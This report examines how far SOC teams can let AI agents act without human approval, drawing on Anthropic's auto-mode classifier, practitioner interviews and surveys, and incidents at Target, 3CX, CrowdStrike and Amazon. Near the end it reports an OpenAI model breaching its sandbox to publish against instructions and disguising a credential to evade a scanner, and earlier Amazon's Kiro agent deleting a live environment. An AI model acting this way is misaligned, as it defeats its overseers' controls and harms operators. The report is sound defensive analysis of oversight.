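In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A SOC agent could make a similar mistake by treating permission to end a user's sessions as permission to disable the account.

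Auto mode would be hard to copy directly in a SOC. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its searches. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in search results. It works for coding because the classifier can compare each action with the user's request. A SOC agent usually starts from an alert instead, and whether it should disable an account depends on evidence that this kind of classifier doesn't receive.

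A fixed list of actions and targets would be a better starting point. Removing the approval request for any of them is still a promotion to automatic remediation and needs a gate, even if the team sees it as reducing clutter.

### Supervising afterwards

A person can also watch the agent's work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them when needed. He makes an exception for work that affects other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

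Anthropic also used an AI model to grade harm in real sessions, but only those its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the difference does not show that auto mode made sessions safer.

A SOC that supervises an agent's actions afterwards needs someone with time to review them. If analysts stop approving session resets and nobody reviews the resets later, then nobody is checking them at all. The reviews also have to happen soon, because finding a wrongful lockout on Friday doesn't help an employee much if they couldn't work on Monday.

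### The argument for moving beyond approval

The case against requiring human approval for every agent action became more prominent in August 2026. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), published on 18 August with its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, pointed out that companies would soon have thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents each made one request per shift and each review took two minutes, the reviews for one shift would take about 33 hours.

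Earlier that month, Anthropic had addressed the quality of human review as well as the volume of requests. It argued that an automatic check that catches more is safer than a largely nominal human check, because people approve nearly everything, missed most of the dangerous commands in a test, and often switch the requests off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* had already used the 93% approval rate to argue that these approvals were not a meaningful security control.

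The main objection to supervising agents after they act is that it works only if someone can undo the action. Anthropic's auto mode partly reflects this by letting edits within a project skip the classifier, because version control makes them easy to review and reverse. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Most SOC actions change live systems, and version control cannot reverse effects such as a wiped laptop or a missed hospital appointment.

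If the agent has passed its gate, having analysts approve every session reset is probably a poor use of their time. Wiping a device still needs approval, but approval will do little good if analysts review the request the way the testers reviewed commands. Since only about 17% of testers caught the danger even early in a session, making requests rarer may not be enough. A request to wipe a device should look different from routine ones and require the analyst to confirm which device will be wiped. The SOC should then test whether analysts catch wrong wipe requests.

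## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Approval logs record people's decisions, but not why they trust an agent with some tasks and not others. The most detailed account of their reasons is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Jonas Thurner of FH Münster, a German university, and six colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. All 25 had used LLMs. Germany's research ministry and a company, nicos AG, supported Thurner's work.

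### Which jobs they would hand over

Participants listed possible uses for an LLM, then placed each one on a grid by impact and feasibility. Writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) scored high on both. One engineer's SOC was still testing automatic report writing at the time of the interview, and the engineer later told the researchers that it was in regular use.

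Detecting anomalies in raw logs scored low on feasibility. Participants doubted that an LLM could process so much data, and they wanted alarms to be predictable. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said.

Triage fell in between. Participants thought an LLM could do it usefully if it could compare each alert with past cases, but most wanted it to assist analysts rather than replace them. None of them had such a system, so their view is a forecast. One analyst had tried triage with an LLM and found its answers too generic for the customers' systems.

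The researchers used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT as the reference point. Models improved a lot during the 16 months of interviews, so some complaints about weak technical knowledge may already be out of date. Complaints about missing local knowledge will probably last longer. One manager's LLM kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, and a stronger model would make the same mistake without the backup schedule.

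### What analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts had a name for alerts like the backup one before LLMs reached the SOC. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives. Other participants separated two things that this phrase combines:

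- A false alarm occurs when a tool reports a security event that did not happen.
- A benign trigger occurs when the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers, though this rests on analysts' impressions, since nobody counted the alerts. If they are right, most of these alerts call for a record of what the organisation has decided to accept, rather than the better detection rules that would reduce false alarms. An agent that can read such a record could safely dismiss many alerts, provided attackers can't use the same exceptions to avoid detection.

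The distinction between benign triggers and false alarms matters less once an agent can act, because an employee locked out over either one is equally unable to work. A SOC should therefore count both as wrong actions and record the cause separately.

Survey respondents also reported very different base rates. One said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The agent in the earlier base-rate example would be right in 49% of its interventions in the first queue and 97% in the second. Two experienced practitioners could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether the same agent is ready for their own SOC.

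### From false alarms to missed attacks

In the later interviews, the main worry had shifted to missed attacks. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong "harmless" verdict does not pursue the attacker. The researchers had included over-reliance in the list of five risks that participants rated, which may have made it more prominent.

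Participants said analysts rely too much on LLMs because of inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and the persuasive way LLMs explain wrong answers. They also thought analysts feel less responsible when a machine shares the decision. One manager described how a tool that works well could lead people to skip one review, then another, until the LLM is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The agent would still officially be in recommendation mode while this happened.

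Most participants wanted an LLM to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for an agent that only passes alerts to analysts, although the extra alerts would add to their fatigue, but it is a bad choice for an agent that disables accounts, because each false positive locks out a legitimate user. A SOC should therefore revisit the alert threshold when it moves an agent to a more autonomous mode.

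Practitioners' views also conflict on who should use these tools. Some participants said only experts can reliably spot an LLM's mistakes, yet a common view was that LLMs help junior staff most. The university SOC described earlier dealt with this by giving its agent only to experienced analysts, which reduced the risk of missed mistakes but excluded junior analysts, who had the most to learn.

### Safeguards recommended and safeguards used

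The participants recommended more safeguards than they used. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, but only one reported using it. Several suggested training a model on their own data, but none had done so. They recommended hosting models on their own machines to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. One security chief said employees had forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT.

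Many practitioners wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could check its conclusions. One engineer objected that an LLM's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong. Others suggested having a second model check the first one's output for mistakes, or requiring two people to approve a new response playbook before anyone uses it.

Human review was the main safeguard that participants described as normal practice. If that review is weak, many of these SOCs have little else to catch mistakes.

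### The dispute over automatic response

Interviewees disagreed about automatic action. One analyst called it too risky. Another said that delay is more dangerous, and that a wrongly locked account is a minor problem because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chiefs said they had no choice but to automate, because their systems trigger billions of alerts a day.

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different actions in mind. The analyst who favoured speed was talking about locking one account. A manager who worried about disruption cited blocking a legitimate partner's domain and isolating a critical server. The two could agree completely, because under the threshold formula given earlier, an agent needs much weaker evidence to lock an ordinary account than to isolate a critical server.

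The security chiefs' argument is strongest for triage. "Billions" probably refers to raw log events, because even large companies report only thousands of alerts a day in surveys. Most of those alerts never lead to containment. If 3,000 alerts a day produced three decisions to isolate a computer, one person could easily make them. The case for automating those decisions would then depend on speed, particularly at night, rather than volume. A large managed service might face enough containment decisions for volume to matter as well.

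One of the chiefs, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed an LLM application that automates parts of incident response, such as triaging impossible-travel alerts. Thurner and colleagues do not report whether the application can also lock accounts, which would make a large difference to the risk.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone discussed the same action. The analyst who opposed automation also doubted that an LLM can understand an attacker's motive, and that objection is about the LLM's judgement, not the harm a particular action does. People also differ in how long they can wait, since "the next day" may be soon enough for an office worker but not for a nurse on a night shift.

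Accountability was another reason for caution. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for an LLM's mistake. A customer whose files ransomware had encrypted would not accept the software as an excuse. European participants disagreed about the law; one said there were no regulations at all, and another called them "showstoppers".

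Many participants were still willing to adopt LLMs because they feared falling behind competitors and attackers. Competitive pressure may explain why a SOC moves an agent to the next stage, but it doesn't show that the agent is ready.

### One security chief's final decision

A Fortune 500 company built its own AI agents using OpenAI's models, according to an undated interview with its security chief (Asplund, *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*). The agents compare new alerts with past ones to identify duplicates and false positives. People still make the final decision on every recommended action and every closure.

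The chief wants to keep this arrangement until the company has more historical data and more confidence in the system, but does not say how much of either is needed. When asked what could run without human approval within 12 months, the chief chose closing false positives and duplicates.

Closing a true duplicate is fairly safe because the original alert stays open, but closing a supposed false positive can hide an attack, the outcome participants in the German study feared most. Before allowing that, the company would need to send a sample of the closed alerts to analysts, as Sophos did.

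### How many teams allow automatic action

Surveys reach more people than interviews but capture less detail. Two recent surveys come from the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Vendors sponsor its reports, so it is not fully independent, but it has less at stake than a company selling an AI agent.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, June 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in security operations. Of these, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work, while 43% used them without a defined role. The report gives no figure for daily alerts or for the share of teams that allow automatic action.

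The closest figures on staged deployment come from a SANS survey of 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations all use AI or plan to. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 39% use AI for automated incident response. Among those already using AI for security, 7% describe their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI agents for security operations centres.

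Neither figure measures the share of teams that let an agent act without approval. "Automated incident response" could include software that prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. A team that lets AI end sessions but take no other action would probably not call itself fully autonomous. Some respondents may have automatic containment switched on in a product like Microsoft Defender without thinking of it as AI. A better survey would name a specific action, such as disabling an employee's account, and ask whether anyone has to approve it first.

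SANS also asked which AI decisions respondents trust without human involvement. Threat classification came first at 49%, while 37% chose incident response and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. It seems odd that more respondents trusted AI to respond to a threat than to confirm one. Some may have been thinking of minor response steps, or of responding after a person has confirmed the attack.

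This confidence often isn't based on measurement. Only 25% of respondents track recall, the share of attacks the AI detects. If both percentages cover the same people, at least three in ten of those who trust AI with incident response don't know how many attacks it misses. About two thirds of respondents said AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year.

Answers also depend on the respondent's role. A vendor survey reported in Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* found that 29% of teams trusted AI to act on its own, compared with 10% of analysts. The gap is plausible because managers in the German study stressed the value of automation, while analysts stressed manual checks. But the survey question did not specify an action, so the percentages are only a starting point for further research.

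Vendors can change the meaning of survey results when they repeat them. In the SANS AI survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response. *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, a blog post by the security automation company Swimlane, concludes that only 37% trust AI. That does not follow, because someone can know a tool's shortcomings and still trust it with a suitable task.

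### Why figures for ignored alerts differ

Estimates of alert load vary partly because some are averages and others are medians. AppSec Adventures' *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025) summarises a survey of 282 security leaders that found an average of 960 alerts a day. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes a Prophet Security survey of 250 people that found a median of about 100. Both could be right, because if nine teams receive 100 alerts a day each and one receives 8,700, the median is 100 and the average is 960.

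Figures for ignored alerts differ even more in what they count. Two further sources are *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, and a survey of 1,450 professionals by the vendor Vectra AI, reported in Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Alerts left unchecked | AppSec Adventures |
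| Nearly half | Alerts left uninvestigated in many organisations | Fuchs |
| 63% | Alerts left unaddressed | Techzine |
| 61% | Teams that ignored an alert that later proved significant | AppSec Adventures |

The last two numbers are almost the same but measure different things. A team that gets 960 alerts a day and leaves 40% unchecked would ignore about 140,000 a year, and it would count towards the 61% if just one of those alerts mattered.

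"Unaddressed" is also ambiguous. It could include an urgent alert that nobody had time to open, which is a failure, or a benign trigger that the team deliberately ignores, which may be good practice. A useful survey question would be how many alerts the team meant to investigate but didn't.

The same ambiguity affects staffing estimates. The SANS *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) page, which summarises Fuchs's paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts at ten minutes per alert. The arithmetic is correct, but if one rule about outdated Java produced 2,000 of those alerts, a single decision could deal with all 2,000.

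### What people say about their own checking

Self-reports are least reliable about how carefully people review an agent's work. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check LLM output, or hidden unauthorised use. They promised anonymity to reduce this problem, and a few participants admitted that they don't always check. Others may believe they check more than they do. The paid testers described earlier missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and a survey of their habits would probably not have revealed this.

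Even honest analysts may be unable to explain their decisions accurately. Moosmann (2026) found in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that only 39% of SOC operators' explanations matched the real root cause. An analyst can therefore reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and an interviewer who hears only the verdict and a confident explanation may not notice.

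Small samples are another weakness. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security*, got answers from only six SOC professionals and tested whether LLMs could stand in for such experts. The models' answers varied less than people's and were closer to the middle of the scale. Using models to enlarge a survey would therefore tend to hide disagreements like the one over locking accounts.

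A SOC can get better answers from its own staff by asking about a specific case, such as which logs an analyst opened before approving that morning's lockout. The team can compare the answer with the access records, whereas an analyst who is asked "Do you check the agent's evidence?" may simply say yes.

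## Incident reports: wrong actions, ignored warnings and late overrides

Incident investigators can check people's accounts against dates and logs, which few interviewers can do, so their reports are good for identifying which safeguard failed. But they can't show how often agents or analysts make mistakes, because nobody publishes reports about days when nothing goes wrong. In two of the five incidents below, software detected an attack and people responded too slowly. In the other three, software took a harmful or unwanted action before anyone stopped it.

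### Target's unused automatic deletion

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target had bought a malware detection system from the security company FireEye. Analysts in Bangalore monitored it and passed alerts to a security team in Minneapolis. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and outside analyses, gives most of these dates:

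- 12 November: the attackers enter the network
- about 28 November: Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server
- 30 November: the attackers install malware on that server to move stolen data out, and FireEye's system raises urgent alerts
- 2–3 December: the attackers update the malware twice, more alerts follow, and stolen data starts to leave
- 12 December: the US Justice Department warns Target about suspicious card activity
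- 15 December: Target confirms the intrusion and removes malware from nearly all its registers

According to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), which summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, Target's security team in Minneapolis did not react to the alerts. Target disputed this in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, saying the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. The difference matters because a team that never opens an alert needs fewer alerts or more people, while one that opens it and reaches the wrong conclusion needs better evidence.

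The evidence seems to have been poor. FireEye's alert gave the threat the generic name "malware.binary". Two outside experts told the newspaper that security staff rarely worry about such labels because they contain little information, and that Target probably received hundreds of them a day.

*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014) includes numbers that incident reports usually lack. Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, testified that the company logged more than a billion activities a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred events for the SOC, where analysts opened dozens of cases. At 300 events a day, the SOC would have received 3,900 from 30 November to 12 December. The attackers installed or updated the malware on the server five times in that period. If each installation or update produced one alert and every other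 event was harmless, about one event in 780 came from the attack, and an analyst who dismissed everything would have been right 99.9% of the time.

FireEye's system could also delete malware automatically. Two people who audited its performance after the breach told Businessweek that Target's team had switched this function off. Mulligan's written testimony doesn't mention it. The experts in the Inquirer said the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched it off, because it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and halted email and web traffic. The security chief of another FireEye customer told Businessweek that teams usually want to make the final decision themselves, but that this puts pressure on them to find and clean infected computers quickly.

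Switching off the function put the system in something like recommendation mode, which was defensible if wrong deletions kept interrupting the business. But someone then had to do the work the software had stopped doing. A team in this position should test whether people do this work, for example by putting a harmless test file on a server and timing the response.

Two days passed between FireEye's first alerts and the first theft of data from Target's network, so an analyst could have taken a whole day to approve the deletion and still been in time. Automatic deletion might not have ended the attack, because the attackers had been in the network for 18 days, had also infected the registers, and could have installed another copy of the malware. But it would at least have delayed them, and a deleted file that kept reappearing would have been harder to dismiss than a generic alert.

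Responsibility for data security was also divided. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-531*, Mulligan said that multiple teams worked on it and reported to several executives. That arrangement can easily leave no one responsible for reopening an alert that another team has closed.

### 3CX's infected phone app

3CX makes business phone software and claims 600,000 customer companies. In March 2023, customers received official versions of its desktop app that contained malware. SentinelOne, a security vendor, says its product stopped the infected installers from running and quarantined them by default, so nobody had to approve the quarantine.

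IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator* dates the rise in SentinelOne's detections of the 3CX app to 22 March. That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other antivirus products were also flagging the app. According to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, 3CX's support team knew about the detections but took no action for a week, until it learned of the attack.

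The customer's question was a natural way to check for a false positive. The app came from a known supplier, its infected files were digitally signed, and security tools do sometimes flag legitimate software. But this check is weak in the first days of a new attack, because the first product to detect the attack will be the only one for a time. Like an empty log search, a lack of alerts from other products proves little unless they would have been expected to detect the attack.

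The case favours automatic action, although SentinelOne benefits from saying so. *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (Thick, 2023), a notice from an Australian IT provider, partly supports SentinelOne's account. SentinelOne's product first flagged the app on Sunday 26 March and in many cases uninstalled it, while official word reached the provider only on Thursday. Even so, the app could spread among the provider's phone customers for about 40 hours, from late Tuesday, almost two days after the first detection, until midday Thursday.

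Keeping the app in quarantine would have caused little disruption even if the detection had been wrong, because users could switch to 3CX's web version. Sonic Internet + Voice's *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (2023) passed on 3CX's advice to do so. Releasing the app was much riskier. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023) warned that the malware stole credentials stored in browsers, and that in some cases the attacker had gone on to work by hand inside the victim's systems. Even a small chance that the detection was right would therefore justify leaving the app blocked.

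An analyst should therefore release a quarantined file only with positive evidence that it is harmless, such as the supplier's confirmation that it has checked that exact version. 3CX also needed a rule for responding to detections. It could have withdrawn the update on 22 March, investigated, and reissued it the next day if the detections were false.

### CrowdStrike's update for everyone at once

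CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is an endpoint security product that the company updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's staff had released the update, a file of detection settings, and no AI agent was involved. The incident is still relevant because it shows how an automated system with a good record can fail everywhere at once.

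The new settings had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare them with. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a combination of this mismatch, the sensor's lack of a check for such reads, and the lack of a test for the 21st field.

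The mismatch had existed for months without causing trouble. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* explains that the tests and earlier releases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read the field's value. The July update was the first to require comparing that value.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) says it released the update because of tests from March, trust in an automatic checker, and the success of earlier releases. The checker had a bug and passed the faulty file. The earlier releases were weak evidence because, by the formula for trials with no mistakes, the three clean releases in April were consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Even 300 clean releases would not have helped if they had all used the wildcard. A security team could make the same mistake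 by testing an agent on 300 office laptops and then letting it isolate servers.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, which is fairly quick for a company-wide response to an unexpected fault. But the replacement didn't fix many of the computers that had already crashed, because they couldn't stay online long enough to receive it, and people had to repair them with a workaround. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release.

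CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers first, waited two hours, and noticed the crashes as quickly as it actually did, the other 99% would have been safe. But most customers would have waited two hours longer for protection, which matters when the update detects an attack already under way. For a fault this severe, even a few minutes on a small group of test computers might have been enough.

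CrowdStrike has since adopted this approach. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the company now releases new settings to a small group first, then to successively larger groups, and rolls them back if it sees problems. The problems to watch for include crashes and sudden rises in false positives. CrowdStrike also planned to test more, including with deliberately malformed input, and to give customers more control over when they receive these updates.

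The same applies when a vendor changes the model or prompt behind a SOC agent. An agent that occasionally locks out the wrong user could, after a faulty update, lock out thousands at once across every customer, including help desk staff. A customer should therefore ask whether it can delay a vendor's updates and restore accounts without the agent.

### Amazon's deleted environment

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter described the event. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours.

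In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require.

Amazon confirmed the interruption but rejected the explanation. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company also says in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence, saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption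 affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only an Amazon system outside AWS. The December outage is better documented.

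The two accounts of what caused that outage differ less than they appear to. Amazon distinguishes access control problems from AI autonomy problems, but an agent's permissions determine its mode, so excessive permissions also give it excessive autonomy. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but engineers usually know when they are about to delete a live system. An engineer who asks an agent to fix something may not expect deletion to be an option.

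Kiro requests authorisation by default, so either the engineer saw and approved the deletion or a broader permission covered it. In the first case, the review failed, as it did for most of the paid testers who were shown a dangerous command. In the second, the agent had moved into auto-remediation mode without a proper gate. Denying the agent's own account the right to delete live systems could have helped in either case, as could requiring a second person to approve any deletion. Amazon later introduced the second of these controls as mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

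A second reviewer can still miss the problem, especially if both people read the same summary from the agent. The restriction on permissions is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. For example, a SOC could give its agent an account that can disable users but not delete them.

The Financial Times notes that the incident was much less severe than a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took many customers' apps and websites offline. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in conventional automation software.

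### OpenAI's pause and return

The six agencies' guidance says organisations should withdraw an agent's autonomy after failures, but not how the agent can regain it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one company's approach, though for a general-purpose model rather than a security agent. The model was for tasks that take hours or days, and a limited number of OpenAI's staff were using it internally.

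In one test, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then published its work. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

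The harm was minor, and the contest arguably benefited, but the override came too late because closing the submission couldn't undo what people had learned from it. The sandbox had also seemed more secure than it was. Earlier models stopped when they reached the barrier, which was little evidence of whether it would hold against a more persistent model. This is another reason to repeat a gate's tests when the underlying model changes.

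In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, and the model then disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

A SOC agent could cause a similar problem without intending to evade a rule. Suppose it is allowed to end sessions, reset passwords and remove suspicious authentication methods, but needs approval to disable an account. Doing all three to one employee could lock that person out as thoroughly as disabling the account would. The approval rule should therefore cover the combined effect of the agent's actions on a user, as well as each command.

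OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring it, the company:

- turned the observed failures into new tests
- trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks
- added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it
- made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring and, several weeks later, as of 20 July 2026, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

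This is a sensible sequence, and most of it would work in a SOC, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI was evaluating its own system and doesn't report the number of replays or the catch rate. The replayed cases were also the ones that had prompted the changes, so they are a better test of whether OpenAI had fixed known problems than of whether it would catch new ones.

OpenAI also points out that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay. If nothing goes wrong, the safeguards may therefore have had nothing to catch. If the agent attempts the bad action in only ten of 20 replays, the team has tested its safeguards only ten times.

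The severity ratings also deserve caution. In one "low-severity" case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the rating, since the damage would have been limited to one machine, but a SOC should rate a near miss by what the action could have done. For example, if an agent tries to isolate a hospital's main server and fails because of a network error, the failure is not evidence that the agent is safe to leave alone.

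### The mistakes and rescues that stay private

None of these incidents involves an LLM agent in a SOC that wrongly contained a live system. Amazon's outage comes closest, but Kiro is a tool for developers and was not responding to a suspected attack. Such mistakes by SOC agents would probably attract little attention. A wrongly locked account usually leads to a call to the help desk, while a large theft of customer data can create a legal duty to tell the public. Target, for example, told the Senate that it had followed state laws on notifying customers. The public record therefore probably overrepresents missed attacks and huge outages relative to small, frequent mistakes.

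Successful overrides are even less visible. If a Target analyst in Minneapolis had deleted the malware on 30 November 2013, there would have been no Senate hearing, and the analyst might have soon forgotten the case. The Target breach can't show that human review usually fails, because nobody outside the company knows how many other attacks its analysts had stopped that year.

Without the total number of actions, it is also hard to compare agents with people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Suppose a company's engineers made 99,000 changes by hand and 1,000 with an agent, and that 20 of the manual changes and one of the agent's caused an outage. The agent would account for only one of the 21 outages, but its outage rate per change would be about five times as high. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the agent's rate depends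 on a single outage.

An organisation can keep a much better record of its own incidents. Amazon says its internal reviews cover problems whether or not customers were affected, so that it can fix them before they grow. A SOC could do the same by logging every wrong proposal that an analyst rejected and every action that someone stopped or reversed, along with the total number of proposals and actions of each type. It should also record who noticed each mistake, because if most wrongful lockouts are found by employees calling the help desk, the agent's supervisors are not catching them.
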